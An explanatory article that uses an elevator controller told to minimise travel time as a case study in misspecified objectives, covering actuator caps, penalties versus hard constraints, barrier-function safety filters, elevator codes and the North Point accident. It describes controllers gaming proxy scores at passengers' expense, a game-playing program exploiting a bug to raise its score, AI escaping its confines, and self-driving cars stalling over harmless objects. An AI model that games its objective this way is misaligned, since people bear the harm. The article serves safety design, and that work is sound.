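# Limiting What an AI Controller Can Do and What It Is Scored On: The Elevator Told to Minimise Travel Time

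## Why a speed metric can override safety, and the ways to stop it

A controller is a program or device, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, that decides what a machine does next from sensor readings. Many controllers are designed to improve a chosen number, and when the machine carries people or does a job, that number often improves if the task ends sooner. This causes problems when speed is the only thing scored. If an elevator's controller is told only to minimise travel time, the best-scoring controller will start and brake as hard as the motor allows, even if that knocks passengers off their feet. It would be working exactly as instructed. Engineers can respond by limiting what the controller can do, changing what they score it on, or both.

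The origin of the elevator case is unclear, and it is best treated as an illustration. It resembles the thought experiments that writers on AI risk have used for years. Jeff Kaufman's *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017) collects several of these, including Nick Bostrom's machine that turns the earth into paperclip factories, but none involves an elevator. Nor does his *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), which summarises the views of a computer scientist at Brown University. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) presents an accident theory that fits the elevator well, but its cases are a vacuum-cleaning robot, a fictional spaceship computer and a chatbot. Kaufman complained that each of the stock examples invites an obvious "why wouldn't you just" reply, after which critics stop listening. For the elevator, the obvious reply is to limit the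 motor. That is a good answer, and the case is useful mainly for finding out how much that limit can prevent.

### The controller and its score

An elevator's actuators, the parts its controller uses to act on the world, are the motor, the brake and the doors. The action space is the full set of commands the controller can issue: motor torque, brake on or off, and doors open or shut. Wiring and code determine the size of that set, regardless of what the designer intended. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a 2018 program that played a video game through the ordinary game controls and found a series of seemingly random moves that exploited a bug, raising its score without further progress in the game. All of those moves were in its action space, but nobody had anticipated how it would use them.

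The objective is the number the controller is built or trained to maximise or minimise, in this case travel time in seconds. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* describes training as gradually tweaking a model's numerical parameters to lower the objective. When a system makes a sequence of predictions, designers may instead define the objective as a reward, which training increases.

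Travel time is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues) separates three things that people tend to merge: the system's internal goal, the measure outsiders use to judge its performance, and what everyone ultimately wanted. The elevator's internal goal is short trips. The building manager may judge it by the number of complaints. The passengers want to arrive soon, without falling or getting hurt. On most days the same trips satisfy all three, so a proxy can look sound for a long time.

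Stuart Russell, whom Kaufman quotes in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), gives a general reason why a speed metric can override safety. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those. The elevator's acceleration is such a variable. It affects the score only through the time it saves, so the controller sacrifices comfort wherever doing so saves time. Leaving comfort out of the score would do little harm if comfort and speed were unrelated. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a household robot with the same defect, which is rewarded for cleaning faster and breaks valuable objects along the way.

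*Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives the argument a mathematical form. In its model, a person cares about *L* features of a world with limited resources, but the machine's reward mentions only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The model gives better outcomes if the reward can refer to the full state of the world, or if the person can revise the reward over time. The result depends heavily on the optimisation continuing indefinitely. An elevator can pursue speed only as far as its motor's torque allows, and a designer can set that limit lower.

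### Four measures and their hazards

Discussions of safe control often run together four different measures: removing an actuator, capping it, narrowing the objective, and adding an independent safety layer.

Removing an actuator eliminates every harm that needs that part. If the controller has no command that opens the doors, no objective, however badly chosen, will lead it to open them between floors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) makes a broader version of this point: systems that only output recommendations typically have limited potential for harm, while machines that directly control industrial processes can do harm that people cannot always correct. Removal works only for parts the task doesn't need, and an elevator needs its motor. The removal also has to last, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat a system's ability to change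 the number or nature of its own actuators as a separate safety question. A system that moves nothing can still do harm. Their example is an "automated philosopher" that outputs only arguments, including convincing ones for suicide.

An elevator needs its motor, but the designer can cap what the controller does with it. An authority limit sets how far or how fast a controller may move an actuator. For example, the drive electronics can block any acceleration above a set value, whatever the controller commands. This prevents excessive motion. A controller scored only on time will probably run at the cap on every trip, because a gentler ride doesn't improve its score, so the designer must choose a value that passengers can accept every day, not just occasionally. The cap doesn't prevent a wrong command that stays within the limit, such as starting smoothly while someone is halfway through the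 door.

Narrowing the objective leaves the machinery unchanged, and the phrase covers two changes with opposite effects. One is to narrow the scope of the task, so that the controller brings the car to the fourth floor and stops, instead of minimising travel time throughout the building indefinitely. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest a related device, an objective with a reachable maximum beyond which further effort gains nothing. If an elevator earns full marks for any trip under forty seconds, it gains nothing by accelerating harder when it is already on course for thirty-five. This addresses the hazard of endless optimisation, including the incentive to interfere with things outside the task. However, the score still doesn't measure how the ride affects passengers, so a rough trip of thirty-five seconds counts for as much as a smooth one.

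The other change, narrowing what the score measures, caused the elevator's trouble. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues trace some safety problems to a metric too narrow or shortsighted to capture progress towards the real goal. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that a system can do harm even when its narrow goal matches a human purpose perfectly, if it cannot balance that goal against others. "Give it a narrow objective" is therefore poor advice until it is clear whether it means limiting what the system can do or what it is scored on.

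An independent safety layer has its own sensors and actuators, and the controller can neither command it nor switch it off. In an elevator, it might be a device that measures the car's speed and grips the rails when the car runs too fast. It provides protection when the other safeguards fail because someone set the cap wrongly, a sensor gives the controller false readings, or the software has a bug. It works equally well against a bad objective and a broken wire, since it doesn't depend on the controller's objective or wiring. But it acts late, and it responds only to conditions its builders thought to sense, so a device that monitors speed does nothing about an open door.

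### Penalties and hard constraints

A designer who wants the score to account for passengers can add a penalty for rough rides, but the controller can still raise its score with a violent jolt that saves enough time. If each second saved earns one point and each jolt loses ten, a jolt that saves twelve seconds raises the score, while one that saves eight lowers it. With a penalty of a hundred points, a jolt that saves more than a hundred seconds still raises the score. A hard constraint instead restricts the controller to rides that stay within a limit, and it takes the fastest of those. Removing or capping an actuator works the same way, provided that the controller cannot undo it, because the missing command is unavailable however much it would improve the score.

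The weights in an objective with several terms are hard to set. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* considers an objective with one term for each of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, and judges from practical experience that precise weights would be very challenging to find and that one law would end up dominating the others. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) reports a mild case, in which the balance of rewards led a trained dispatcher to favour passengers' time over energy use. Changing that balance would have required retraining. Weights can also favour caution too much. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Sadigh, a Stanford specialist in human-robot interaction, describes getting stuck behind self-driving cars that had stalled to avoid objects as harmless as a drifting plastic bag.

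The drawback of a hard constraint is that it applies even when breaking it would be worthwhile. A passenger in cardiac arrest, for example, would gladly accept a rougher ride. Williams and Yampolskiy make this point about a cleaning robot, which may knock over a vase to save someone's life but not to finish the floor. They also doubt that written rules are enough. In sport and tax law, people who want to win or pay less look for moves that follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose, and the rule-makers then write more rules. An optimising controller searches for such moves too. A limit on average acceleration, for instance, would still allow short, violent peaks. Hard limits are still the better choice for physical quantities that an engineer can measure directly, such as peak acceleration or car speed, because the designer can pick the number without first guessing how much time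 a future trip might save.

### Harm, power and accident theory

Williams and Yampolskiy give a general reason for putting limits in the hardware. They wrote that the harm AI systems of their day could do was "limited to power that we put directly in their control". If so, a clever controller and a stupid one wired to the same motor would have the same worst case, and the need for protection would depend more on what a system moves than on how sophisticated it is. Their example is robotic welding equipment, which has several layers of protection because of the injuries it could cause, even though its control system need not be complex.

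They propose estimating the worst case by imagining that a human adversary has taken control of the component and is using it to do as much damage as possible. An accident will almost always do less damage. By their count, some degree of malicious intent played a part in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures.

Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the estimate is rough. For a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant, one analyst might put the maximum damage at a lost day of production, since a backup system exists. Another might assume that the backup also fails and count the loss of the core, and a third might add a containment failure and count harm to millions of people. Their own maximum for a Roomba vacuum cleaner was a few hundred dollars, for toppled furniture or a robot driven down the stairs. They later added a footnote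 about a similar robot that had tangled itself in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. The robot had used only its own moving parts, so the principle still held, but the list of things those parts could do was incomplete.

The nuclear example also shows why it is not enough to bound one component. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), on which Williams and Yampolskiy build, attributes certain disasters to two properties of whole systems. Tight coupling means dense, strong connections between parts, so that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Complex interactions are those with sudden jumps and thresholds, whose behaviour a person cannot extrapolate from a few observations. A system with both will sooner or later have an accident that its operators cannot make sense of. Williams and Yampolskiy turn the two properties into a grid of accident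 risk, adapted from Samir Shrivastava and colleagues:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

They class rail transport as a tightly coupled system with linear interactions, and a single elevator probably belongs in the same category, at medium risk. For systems at medium risk or above, they advise reducing complexity around the AI component and centralising control there.

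According to the same account, whether people can intervene in time depends on how quickly a command takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how closely anyone watches it, and whether an operator can correct the fault. An elevator motor responds almost at once and usually nobody is watching it, so human oversight offers little protection during a trip, which strengthens the case for automatic equipment. Intervening is easier after the trip, because the owner can take the car out of service and people can use the stairs.

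High reliability theorists dispute Perrow's pessimism by pointing to organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents, which they credit to training, redundancy and vigilance. Shrivastava and colleagues reconcile the two views by arguing that safety can erode over time. A good record breeds complacency, local practice drifts away from written procedure, and a system that was safe at the outset faces an emergency its operators are no longer ready for. The independent safety layer is vulnerable to this drift because people have to inspect it, and years without an incident make inspection look like a waste. Extra protection can also add coupling and confusion. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and left the operators worse informed.

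Little of this accident theory depends on the state of AI, except the claim that a system's harm is limited by the power people give it, which rests on two assumptions. First, Williams and Yampolskiy assumed that the systems of 2021 either didn't try to break out of their confines or couldn't, and that artificial general intelligence, a system with human-like breadth, was well out of reach. Software agents now run code and use networked tools, so for them this assumption needs checking case by case. Second, the damage estimate is based on what a human saboteur could do, because the true worst case would be fantastically unlikely or would require a superhuman controller. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had already noted that a system that uses objects around it as tools can have a greater physical effect than its own parts suggest. How well limits on actuators hold against much more capable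 systems is still disputed. The 2021 bound still holds for an elevator controller with a fixed peak torque, no network connection and no way to rewrite its own drive limits, because its safety depends little on either assumption.

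## An elevator motor controller told to minimise travel time

A dispatcher decides which car answers which call, so the motor controller only has to move one car from one floor to another in as few seconds as possible. The car travels a distance d, starting and ending at rest, and the drive allows the same maximum acceleration a for speeding up and braking. We ignore jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, for now.

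With no limit on speed, the fastest trip speeds up at a over the first half of the distance and brakes at a over the second. Each half takes √(d/a) seconds, so the whole trip takes

T = 2√(d/a)

If the car may not exceed a speed v, and the trip is long enough to reach it, the time becomes

T = d/v + v/a

For a trip of 30 m, about ten storeys, and a speed limit of 2.5 m/s, the two formulas give these times:

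| Acceleration | Time, no speed limit | Top speed reached | Time, limit of 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 11.0 s | 5.5 m/s | 14.50 s |
| 5 m/s² | 4.9 s | 12.2 m/s | 12.50 s |
| 10 m/s² | 3.5 s | 17.3 m/s | 12.25 s |

A standing passenger feels acceleration as a change in weight. At 1 m/s², someone riding up weighs a tenth more than usual at the start and a tenth less during braking, and can stand through both without a handrail. At 5 m/s², the passenger weighs half as much again as usual for the first half of the trip, then suddenly drops to half the usual weight. Anyone carrying a child or leaning on a stick is likely to fall. At 10 m/s², the braking exceeds gravity (9.81 m/s²), so the car slows faster than the passenger, whose feet leave the floor and are nearly 30 cm above it by the time the car stops. The trip down is worse because the floor drops away at the start and, once the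 car begins to brake, hits the passenger's feet at about 3.4 m/s, equivalent to jumping off a ledge almost 60 cm high.

The speed limit reduces the time that rough driving saves. Raising the acceleration from 1 to 10 m/s² saves 7.5 seconds without the limit and only 2.25 seconds with it. A controller scored on time alone will still accelerate harder to save those 2.25 seconds, so a speed limit alone makes the jolts shorter but no gentler.

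This changes if the drive also limits jerk to j. The time for a trip that reaches full speed is then d/v + v/a + a/j. With j at 1 m/s³ and a at 1 m/s², the 30 m trip takes 15.5 seconds. The sum of the last two terms is smallest at a = √(vj), which is 1.58 m/s² here. The car cannot accelerate harder than that anyway, because it would reach its top speed first. Limits on speed and jerk together therefore bound acceleration, even if nobody sets a limit for it.

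### A penalty on acceleration

Suppose that the designer leaves acceleration free and charges for it instead, adding λ seconds to the score for every m/s². With no speed limit, the controller minimises 2√(d/a) + λa. The derivative with respect to a is zero where λ = √d / a^(3/2), so the best acceleration is

a* = (d/λ²)^(1/3)

To get 1 m/s² on the 30 m trip, the designer sets λ to √30, about 5.5. On a 120 m trip, the same λ gives 1.59 m/s². The extra acceleration cuts the trip from 21.9 to 17.4 seconds, and the 4.5 seconds saved outweigh the 3.2 added to the penalty. On a single-floor trip of 3 m, the same λ gives only 0.46 m/s², and the ride takes 5.1 seconds when it could comfortably take 3.5. The penalty is therefore too lax on long trips and too strict on short ones. Keeping the acceleration at 1 m/s² everywhere would require changing λ with distance, so that λ = √d, and a designer who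 can calculate that already knows what the cap should be. Setting the cap directly is simpler and works at every distance.

A speed limit fixes much of this. When the car reaches full speed, the controller minimises v/a + λa, which gives a* = √(v/λ), so the acceleration no longer depends on distance. With v at 2.5 m/s and λ at 2.5, the acceleration is 1 m/s² on every trip long enough to reach full speed and lower on shorter trips. But the weight λ is right only for the elevator it was tuned on, and the same software in a tower whose elevators run at 10 m/s would accelerate them at 2 m/s².

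The elevator is also an easy case, because for any single trip some λ produces the acceleration the designer wants. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives an example in which no coefficient works. Its objective and its constraint trade off along a quarter circle that bulges away from the corner where both are low. Minimising a weighted sum on such a curve always leads to one end or the other. A coefficient above 1 satisfies the constraint with room to spare but makes the objective substantially worse, and a smaller one violates the constraint. A fixed penalty can reach only the points of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, so a designer cannot reach a point in a dent of the curve by adjusting the weight. Anyone who replaces the formula for a* with a trained network may meet this problem and won't easily see it in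 advance.

A cap on every trip is stricter than a limit on the average across trips, which would let many smooth rides offset a violent one. Some researchers impose average limits on simulated agents.

### A filter based on braking distance

An acceleration cap doesn't keep the car inside the shaft. A car travelling at 2.5 m/s towards the lowest landing, one metre away, can stay within a cap of 1 m/s² and still overrun, because at that rate it needs more than three metres to stop. The car needs a limit that depends on its position and speed. A safety filter provides one by checking each command and replacing any that would make a safe stop impossible.

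Let x be the distance to the last stopping point ahead, v the speed towards it, and b the deceleration the brake can deliver. Stopping takes v²/(2b) metres, so the distance to spare is

h = x − v²/(2b)

The safe set contains every combination of position and speed for which h is zero or more. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defines safe sets in this form, with h zero on the boundary and positive inside. The set is "forward invariant" if a system that starts in it never leaves. According to *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024), Nagumo found necessary and sufficient conditions for this in the 1940s. The word "barrier" comes from optimisation, where mathematicians add a barrier function to the quantity being minimised to keep the solution away from undesirable regions. Control engineers instead use the function to constrain the command, which suits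 the elevator better for the reasons above.

The constraint limits how fast the spare distance may shrink. The distance x falls at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u, the commanded acceleration, so h changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − vu/b

The control barrier condition is ḣ ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the end of the shaft h is large, and the car may use up its spare distance quickly. Near the end it must use it up slowly, and at h = 0 it may not use up any more. Substituting for ḣ and rearranging, with v positive, gives a limit on the command:

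u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose a car is moving at 2.5 m/s, with b at 1 m/s² and α at 1 per second. Ten metres from the last stopping point, h is 6.9 m and the limit on u is 1.75 m/s². This is above the drive's own cap, so the filter changes nothing. At 5.6 m the limit reaches zero and the car may no longer speed up. At 5 m it must brake slightly. If it were still moving at 2.5 m/s at 3.13 m, the limit would be −1 m/s², which is full braking and just enough to stop in time. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With α at 5 per second, the limit reaches zero only at 3.6 m.

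For a machine with several motors, engineers need a small optimisation to find a command that meets the constraint while serving the task. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses a quadratic program for this. An elevator has one motor, so the filter can pass on the smaller of the controller's command and the limit.

*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states the theorem that makes the method attractive, for the case where the model is known. Any controller keeps the system in the safe set if it picks a permitted command in every state of that set and its commands are Lipschitz continuous, which rules out sudden jumps between neighbouring states. The theorem places no condition on the controller's objective, so the guarantee is the same whether the controller minimises travel time, follows a trained network or pursues an absurd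 goal, as long as the filter determines the final command.

The smoothness condition matters here because the fastest trip in the table switches instantly from full acceleration to full braking, which real drives cannot do. If the jerk limit of 1 m/s³ also applies to braking, the car takes a second to reach full deceleration and needs about 1.2 m more to stop than the formula for h allows. The filter must then account for the current acceleration. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* covers "high order" versions of the method, for systems where the command affects h only through an intermediate stage, as it does here.

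The brake may also differ from the model. A filter built for b = 1 m/s² lets the car approach at 2.5 m/s until 3.13 m remain. If worn linings or a heavy load reduce the real deceleration to 0.8 m/s², the car needs 3.91 m and passes the last stopping point at 1.1 m/s, even though the mathematics was correct. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) acknowledges that noise and modelling errors might force a system out of its safe set. In theory the barrier condition then drives it back, but the elevator would have to brake harder than b, which it cannot do if the brake is already at its limit. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger set. In a shaft, that larger set corresponds to some empty space beyond the last landing.

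Designers can add a safety margin with little increase in travel time. If the filter and the normal braking both assume a deceleration of 0.8 m/s² from the start, the 30 m trip takes 14.8 seconds instead of 14.5. The difficulty is knowing that 0.8 m/s² is low enough when the car is overloaded and the brake is badly adjusted.

### Equipment the controller cannot command

If the filter reads the same position sensor as the controller, one false reading defeats both, so elevator codes require protection that depends on neither. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Lifts for the Transport of Persons and Goods* (2022) is largely based on ISO 8100-1, the international counterpart of the European standard EN 81-20. The North American equivalent is ASME A17.1. Tanno's *Understanding the Requirements of the New EN-81 Standards* describes such documents as industry guidelines rather than legislation, but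 governments can make them binding. California's Department of Industrial Relations did so in *Speed Governors* (1998) by incorporating a section of the 1996 edition of ASME A17.1 into its rules for new elevators.

Protection starts with the drive. Under the Indian standard, a half-loaded car on a normal power supply may not exceed its rated speed by more than 5 per cent in mid-travel, which limits the 2.5 m/s elevator to 2.63 m/s. A timer also cuts the motor's power if the motor does not turn when started, or if an obstacle stops the descending car or counterweight and the ropes slip on their pulley. It must act within 45 seconds or the normal time for the full travel plus ten seconds, whichever is shorter. If the 30 m trip is the building's longest, the limit is 24.5 seconds. These measures deal with excessive commands and stalled machinery but offer little protection against a fault in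 the drive electronics.

Doors take up part of every journey, so a controller scored on total time would slam them. The Bureau of Indian Standards limits the force needed to hold back an automatic sliding door to 150 newtons after the first third of its travel, and the kinetic energy of the closing panels to 10 joules. For 100 kg panels, 10 joules corresponds to 0.45 m/s. A light curtain or similar sensor must reopen the doors when someone crosses the entrance. If that sensor fails, or the system switches it off because something keeps blocking it, the energy limit drops to 4 joules, or 0.28 m/s for the same panels, and a warning sounds as they close. Lowering the energy limit when the machine can no longer detect people is sensible for any actuator that works near them.

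The door interlocks prevent the car from starting while someone is in the doorway, which an acceleration cap would allow if the start were smooth. A landing door must stay locked unless the car has stopped, or is about to stop, within 20 cm of that floor, or 35 cm where the car door and the landing door move together. The car must not start or keep moving with a door open, except when levelling at a landing or during certain maintenance operations. A contact on each lock confirms that the door is secure, and the contact may close only after the bolt has engaged by at least 7 mm.

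Engineers wire these contacts, and those of other protective devices, into a circuit called the safety chain. When any contact opens, the circuit cuts power to the motor and the brake, whatever the controller commands. Springs or weights then press the brake shut, since only a continuous current holds it open. The brake's mechanical parts come in two sets, and either set alone must be able to stop a car carrying its rated load. One permitted way of cutting the motor's supply uses two separate switches in series. If one sticks closed, the system must detect the fault and block further movement, at the latest when the car next changes direction.

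A drive fault can also move the car away from a landing while people are getting in or out. The Indian standard requires elevators to detect this movement and stop the car within 1.2 m of the landing. At least a metre of the doorway must remain clear so that the car doesn't crush someone halfway through it. This protection must work without help from any part that controls or stops the car in normal operation, unless that part has built-in redundancy and monitors itself. An ordinary machine brake may be used if it meets those conditions, which saves money but makes the protection less independent of the normal equipment.

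### From overspeed to the bottom of the shaft

If the car still goes too fast, an overspeed governor responds. Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department explains how one works in its report on a 2013 accident, *Technical Investigation Report on Lift Incident at 478-480 King's Road, North Point* (2013). A thin rope attached to the car turns a wheel as the car moves. Two weights on the governor swing outwards as the wheel spins faster, and at a set speed they open a switch that cuts power to the motor. If the car continues to gain speed, the weights release a spring-loaded catch, the pawl, which drops into a toothed wheel. That wheel then presses a shoe against the rope and grips it. Because the car is still descending, the gripped rope pulls a lever on the car and draws wedges against the guide rails. These wedges are the safety gear, and the car's downward motion tightens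 them.

For an elevator with a rated speed v above 1 m/s, the Indian standard sets the governor's tripping speed between 1.15v and 1.25v + 0.25/v. At 2.5 m/s the range is 2.88 to 3.23 m/s, and the standard recommends a setting close to the top. The California Code of Regulations' *Governors*, which applies to installations contracted before 25 October 1998, gives similar figures. For a rated speed of 500 feet per minute (2.54 m/s), the overspeed switch must open by 563 feet per minute and the governor must trip by 625 (3.18 m/s). The switch opens first because a controlled stop by the ordinary brake is gentler on the passengers and the machine. The safety gear is for broken ropes, a failed brake or a motor that keeps driving the car down.

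Software plays no part in applying the safety gear. The Indian standard forbids tripping the gear by electrical, hydraulic or pneumatic devices. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Car and Counterweight Safeties* also forbids using such devices to hold the gear back, and it requires a field test in which the motor drives the car downwards at full power until the gear has fully applied. A time-minimising controller with no speed limit might drive the car the same way, and the gear has to stop the car anyway. Once applied, the gear releases only when the car moves up, and under the Indian standard a competent maintenance person must return the elevator to service.

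The usual type of safety gear must slow a freely falling car with its rated load at an average of between 0.2 and 1 times gravity, or about 2 to 10 m/s². A controller that braked at 5 m/s² would therefore brake as hard as an emergency stop on every trip. California's rules set the stopping distance at between 0.5 and 1.7 m for a governor speed of 625 feet per minute. *A17/B44 Type B Safety Stopping, Part One*, in the trade magazine Elevator World, describes gear with a reasonably constant retarding force, so the stopping distance varies with the car's mass and speed. *A17/B44 Type B Safety Stopping, Part Two* explains that delays in the linkage let the car gain speed before the wedges grip. In free fall, each tenth of a second of delay adds about 1 m/s.

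Buffers in the pit catch a car that passes the lowest landing too slowly to trip the governor, such as the one that arrived at 1.1 m/s because its filter overestimated the brake. Spring buffers are permitted only for rated speeds up to 1 m/s, while oil buffers can be used at any speed. For a rated speed of 2.5 m/s, the Indian standard requires an oil buffer to have a stroke of at least 42 cm. If a car hits an oil buffer at 115 per cent of its rated speed, the buffer must stop it with an average deceleration no greater than that of gravity.

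All these devices are themselves built for a rated load and a range of speeds. The Electrical and Mechanical Services Department's *Technical Investigation Report on Lift Incident at Selwyn Factory Building* describes an October 2014 incident in which people overloaded a car beyond its design conditions. The car slipped downwards and gathered speed, and the governor correctly triggered the safety gear. The brake and safety gear worked as built, but the load was more than they were built for, so they only slowed the car, which stopped after hitting the buffer. *The Lifts Regulations 2016*, the British law on the subject, address overloading before the car moves by requiring designs that prevent a normal start above the rated load. They also require an overspeed governor, unless the drive is designed so that the car cannot go too fast.

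In California, safety gear must not stop a car that is going up, but cars do sometimes run away upward. The counterweight usually balances the car plus about half its rated load, so it is heavier than a nearly empty car and will pull it up if the brake fails. Zhang described one such case in *Hong Kong lift accident that injured two people caused by braking system*. In April 2018, a brake malfunctioned at Waterside Plaza and the car crashed into the top of the 46-storey block, critically injuring two people. The Indian standard requires separate protection for an ascending car, which may act on the car, the counterweight, the ropes, the main pulley or its shaft. This protection must not slow an empty car at more than 1 g, because above that rate anyone inside would leave the floor.

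None of this equipment protects passengers from harsh acceleration, the hazard that began the case. A car that goes from rest to 2.5 m/s at 5 m/s² with its doors shut can knock passengers over without triggering the governor, the interlocks or the buffers. Only the limits on acceleration and jerk prevent that, so they belong in the drive, where the controller cannot change them. The designer should know that these limits are the only layer of protection, though one layer may be enough because a rough ride is less dangerous than a fall down the shaft.

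### The accident at North Point

On the evening of 2 March 2013, seven people were riding up from the ground floor of a commercial building in North Point, Hong Kong. Their elevator dated from 1974 and was rated at 1 m/s. As it reached the first floor, all four suspension ropes broke at almost the same time and the car fell to the bottom of the shaft. All seven were injured, and Lau and Ngo, in *Seven injured in lift accident in North Point building*, reported that three were in critical condition.

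The Electrical and Mechanical Services Department ruled out overloading because the seven passengers weighed an estimated 455 kg, about half the rated load of 900 kg. The machine's brake passed its test, but it acts on the pulley, so it could not stop a car whose ropes had broken. The ropes had gone without enough lubricant for a long time after their replacement in September 2010. Their fibre cores had dried out, and the steel strands had ground against one another. Samples from the unworn ends broke at an average of 69.8 kN, above the certified 58.8 kN. Samples from near the breaks averaged 38.5 kN, and the weakest failed at 23.7 kN.

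The governor should have stopped the falling car. Its switch was set to cut the motor's power at 1.3 m/s, and investigators found it open, but cutting the power does not stop a falling car. At 1.4 m/s, the speed at which it was meant to apply the safety gear, the governor released its pawl. The pawl came close to the toothed wheel but never fully engaged. Its spring was improperly connected and deformed at the end, and the pin on which the pawl turned was rusty. The shoe therefore never gripped the rope, and the investigators found no clamping marks on the guide rails. The car hit its spring buffer at more than 2.7 m/s. Under the 115 per cent rule in the Indian standard, a buffer for this elevator would need to absorb an impact at 1.15 m/s, which has less than a fifth of the energy of the actual impact.

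The same neglect wore all four ropes to a similar extent, so they failed together despite their number and the safety factor of at least 12 for such ropes. The governor shared no parts with the ropes, but the same people maintained it. An engineer from the maintenance contractor had carried out the annual examination about three months earlier. The South China Morning Post's *Lift plunge engineer jailed for failing to carry out thorough inspection* reports that he checked 30 cm sections of three of the four 20-metre ropes and signed a certificate that he knew was false. His five-month sentence was the first jail term under Hong Kong's elevator safety law, the newspaper reported.

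The governor and safety gear worked in another case in the city. The Standard's *EMSD investigates snapped elevator cable at Sham Shui Po building* describes an elevator installed in 1979 whose drive machine moved out of position and whose four ropes all broke. The safety gear stopped the car just below the first floor, and nobody was hurt.

The two outcomes differed because a small mechanism moved when it had to in one case but not in the other. The current Indian standard lets designers assume that it will move. They need not consider the failure of a safety component that has passed its type test and meets all the requirements, and they may assume that owners keep components in good repair. Without such assumptions, every protective device would need a backup, and every backup would need another. The standard relies on inspection to address the remaining risk. After North Point, the regulator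 suspended the contractor's registration for six months and announced that engineers would have to submit detailed reports on the ropes after every annual examination.

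## An elevator dispatcher trained to cut waiting time

A dispatcher only assigns cars to calls. It cannot command a motor, a brake or a door, so it cannot throw anyone off their feet. The chosen car's controller drives the car to the floor within its usual limits, with the governor and the safety chain as backup. Designers can therefore let a dispatcher learn by trial and error at little physical risk, since a bad decision usually means only a long wait. But the long waits may fall on the same few people every day, and a score based on average time does not penalise that.

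When someone presses a landing button, the dispatcher receives the floor and usually the direction of travel, but not the destination or the number of people waiting. Zhang, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Networks for Predictive Group Elevator Control*, name average waiting time as the usual objective, though some systems also score total travel time or energy. Choosing a car is difficult because the choice affects people who have not yet arrived. Nikovski and Brand (2012), in *Marginalizing Out Future Passengers in Group Elevator Control*, describe a morning rush in which a single car stands in the lobby and someone calls from an upper floor. Sending that car gives the shortest wait for the people already waiting, but it leaves the lobby without a car while a crowd builds up. A car already upstairs might take a few seconds longer to reach the caller but save the lobby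 passengers far more time. Nikovski and Brand say that conventional dispatchers commonly make the short-sighted choice and send the lobby car.

An exact calculation is infeasible because six cars and ten waiting calls already allow about 60 million assignments. Reinforcement learning avoids this calculation by having the program try actions, receive a reward after each, and gradually improve its estimates of which actions lead to more reward later.

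### The Amsterdam simulation

*Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* applies this method to six elevators that serve fifteen floors at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The researchers recorded button presses there in June 2023 and inferred when passengers arrived and where they went. A button press doesn't show how many people are travelling together, so they drew group sizes from a statistical distribution. All training and testing took place in a simulator built from these data.

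The dispatcher acts only when someone presses a landing button. It may send one, two or three of the six cars, which gives 6 + 15 + 20 = 41 possible actions. Each chosen car adds the floor to its list of stops. Fixed rules make each car stop wherever a passenger inside has asked to get off, and finish its stops in one direction before reversing. A neural network receives 28 numbers: the floor and direction of the call, the time, the day of the week, and each car's position, speed, load and general busyness. It estimates the future reward for each of the 41 actions, and the dispatcher takes the action with the highest estimate.

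Converted to seconds, the rewards are:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each second that a passenger waits or rides | −0.1 |
| Each second that a car moves | −0.1 |
| A passenger boards | +2 |
| A passenger arrives | +2 |
| A car stops for a call but is already full | −10 |
| The dispatcher sends no car (possible in one design only) | −100 |

The running penalty on passengers' time is the main objective. The researchers added the bonuses for boarding and arriving because the dispatcher learns faster from earlier feedback, and at busy times it makes many other decisions before a given passenger gets out. A second of car movement carries the same penalty as a second of one passenger's time, so an extra car is worth sending if it saves passengers more seconds in total than it adds in movement.

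Rewards also count for 5 per cent less with each further decision, so a penalty fourteen calls ahead has about half its full weight. Because calls come faster at busy times, the dispatcher then plans over a shorter period. The researchers tried discounting by elapsed time instead, but this made training unstable because the gap between calls ranged from a tenth of a second to several hours at night.

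The dispatcher trained for ten million decisions on a record of only 27,684, so it went through each one about 361 times. The researchers then compared it on separate data with a rule that many ThyssenKrupp elevators use. For each car, the rule estimates how long the new passenger would take to reach the destination, adds the delay this would cause for everyone the car is already serving, and picks the car with the lowest total. This is a demanding comparison because the rule minimises travel time directly and did better than five simpler rules in the same simulator.

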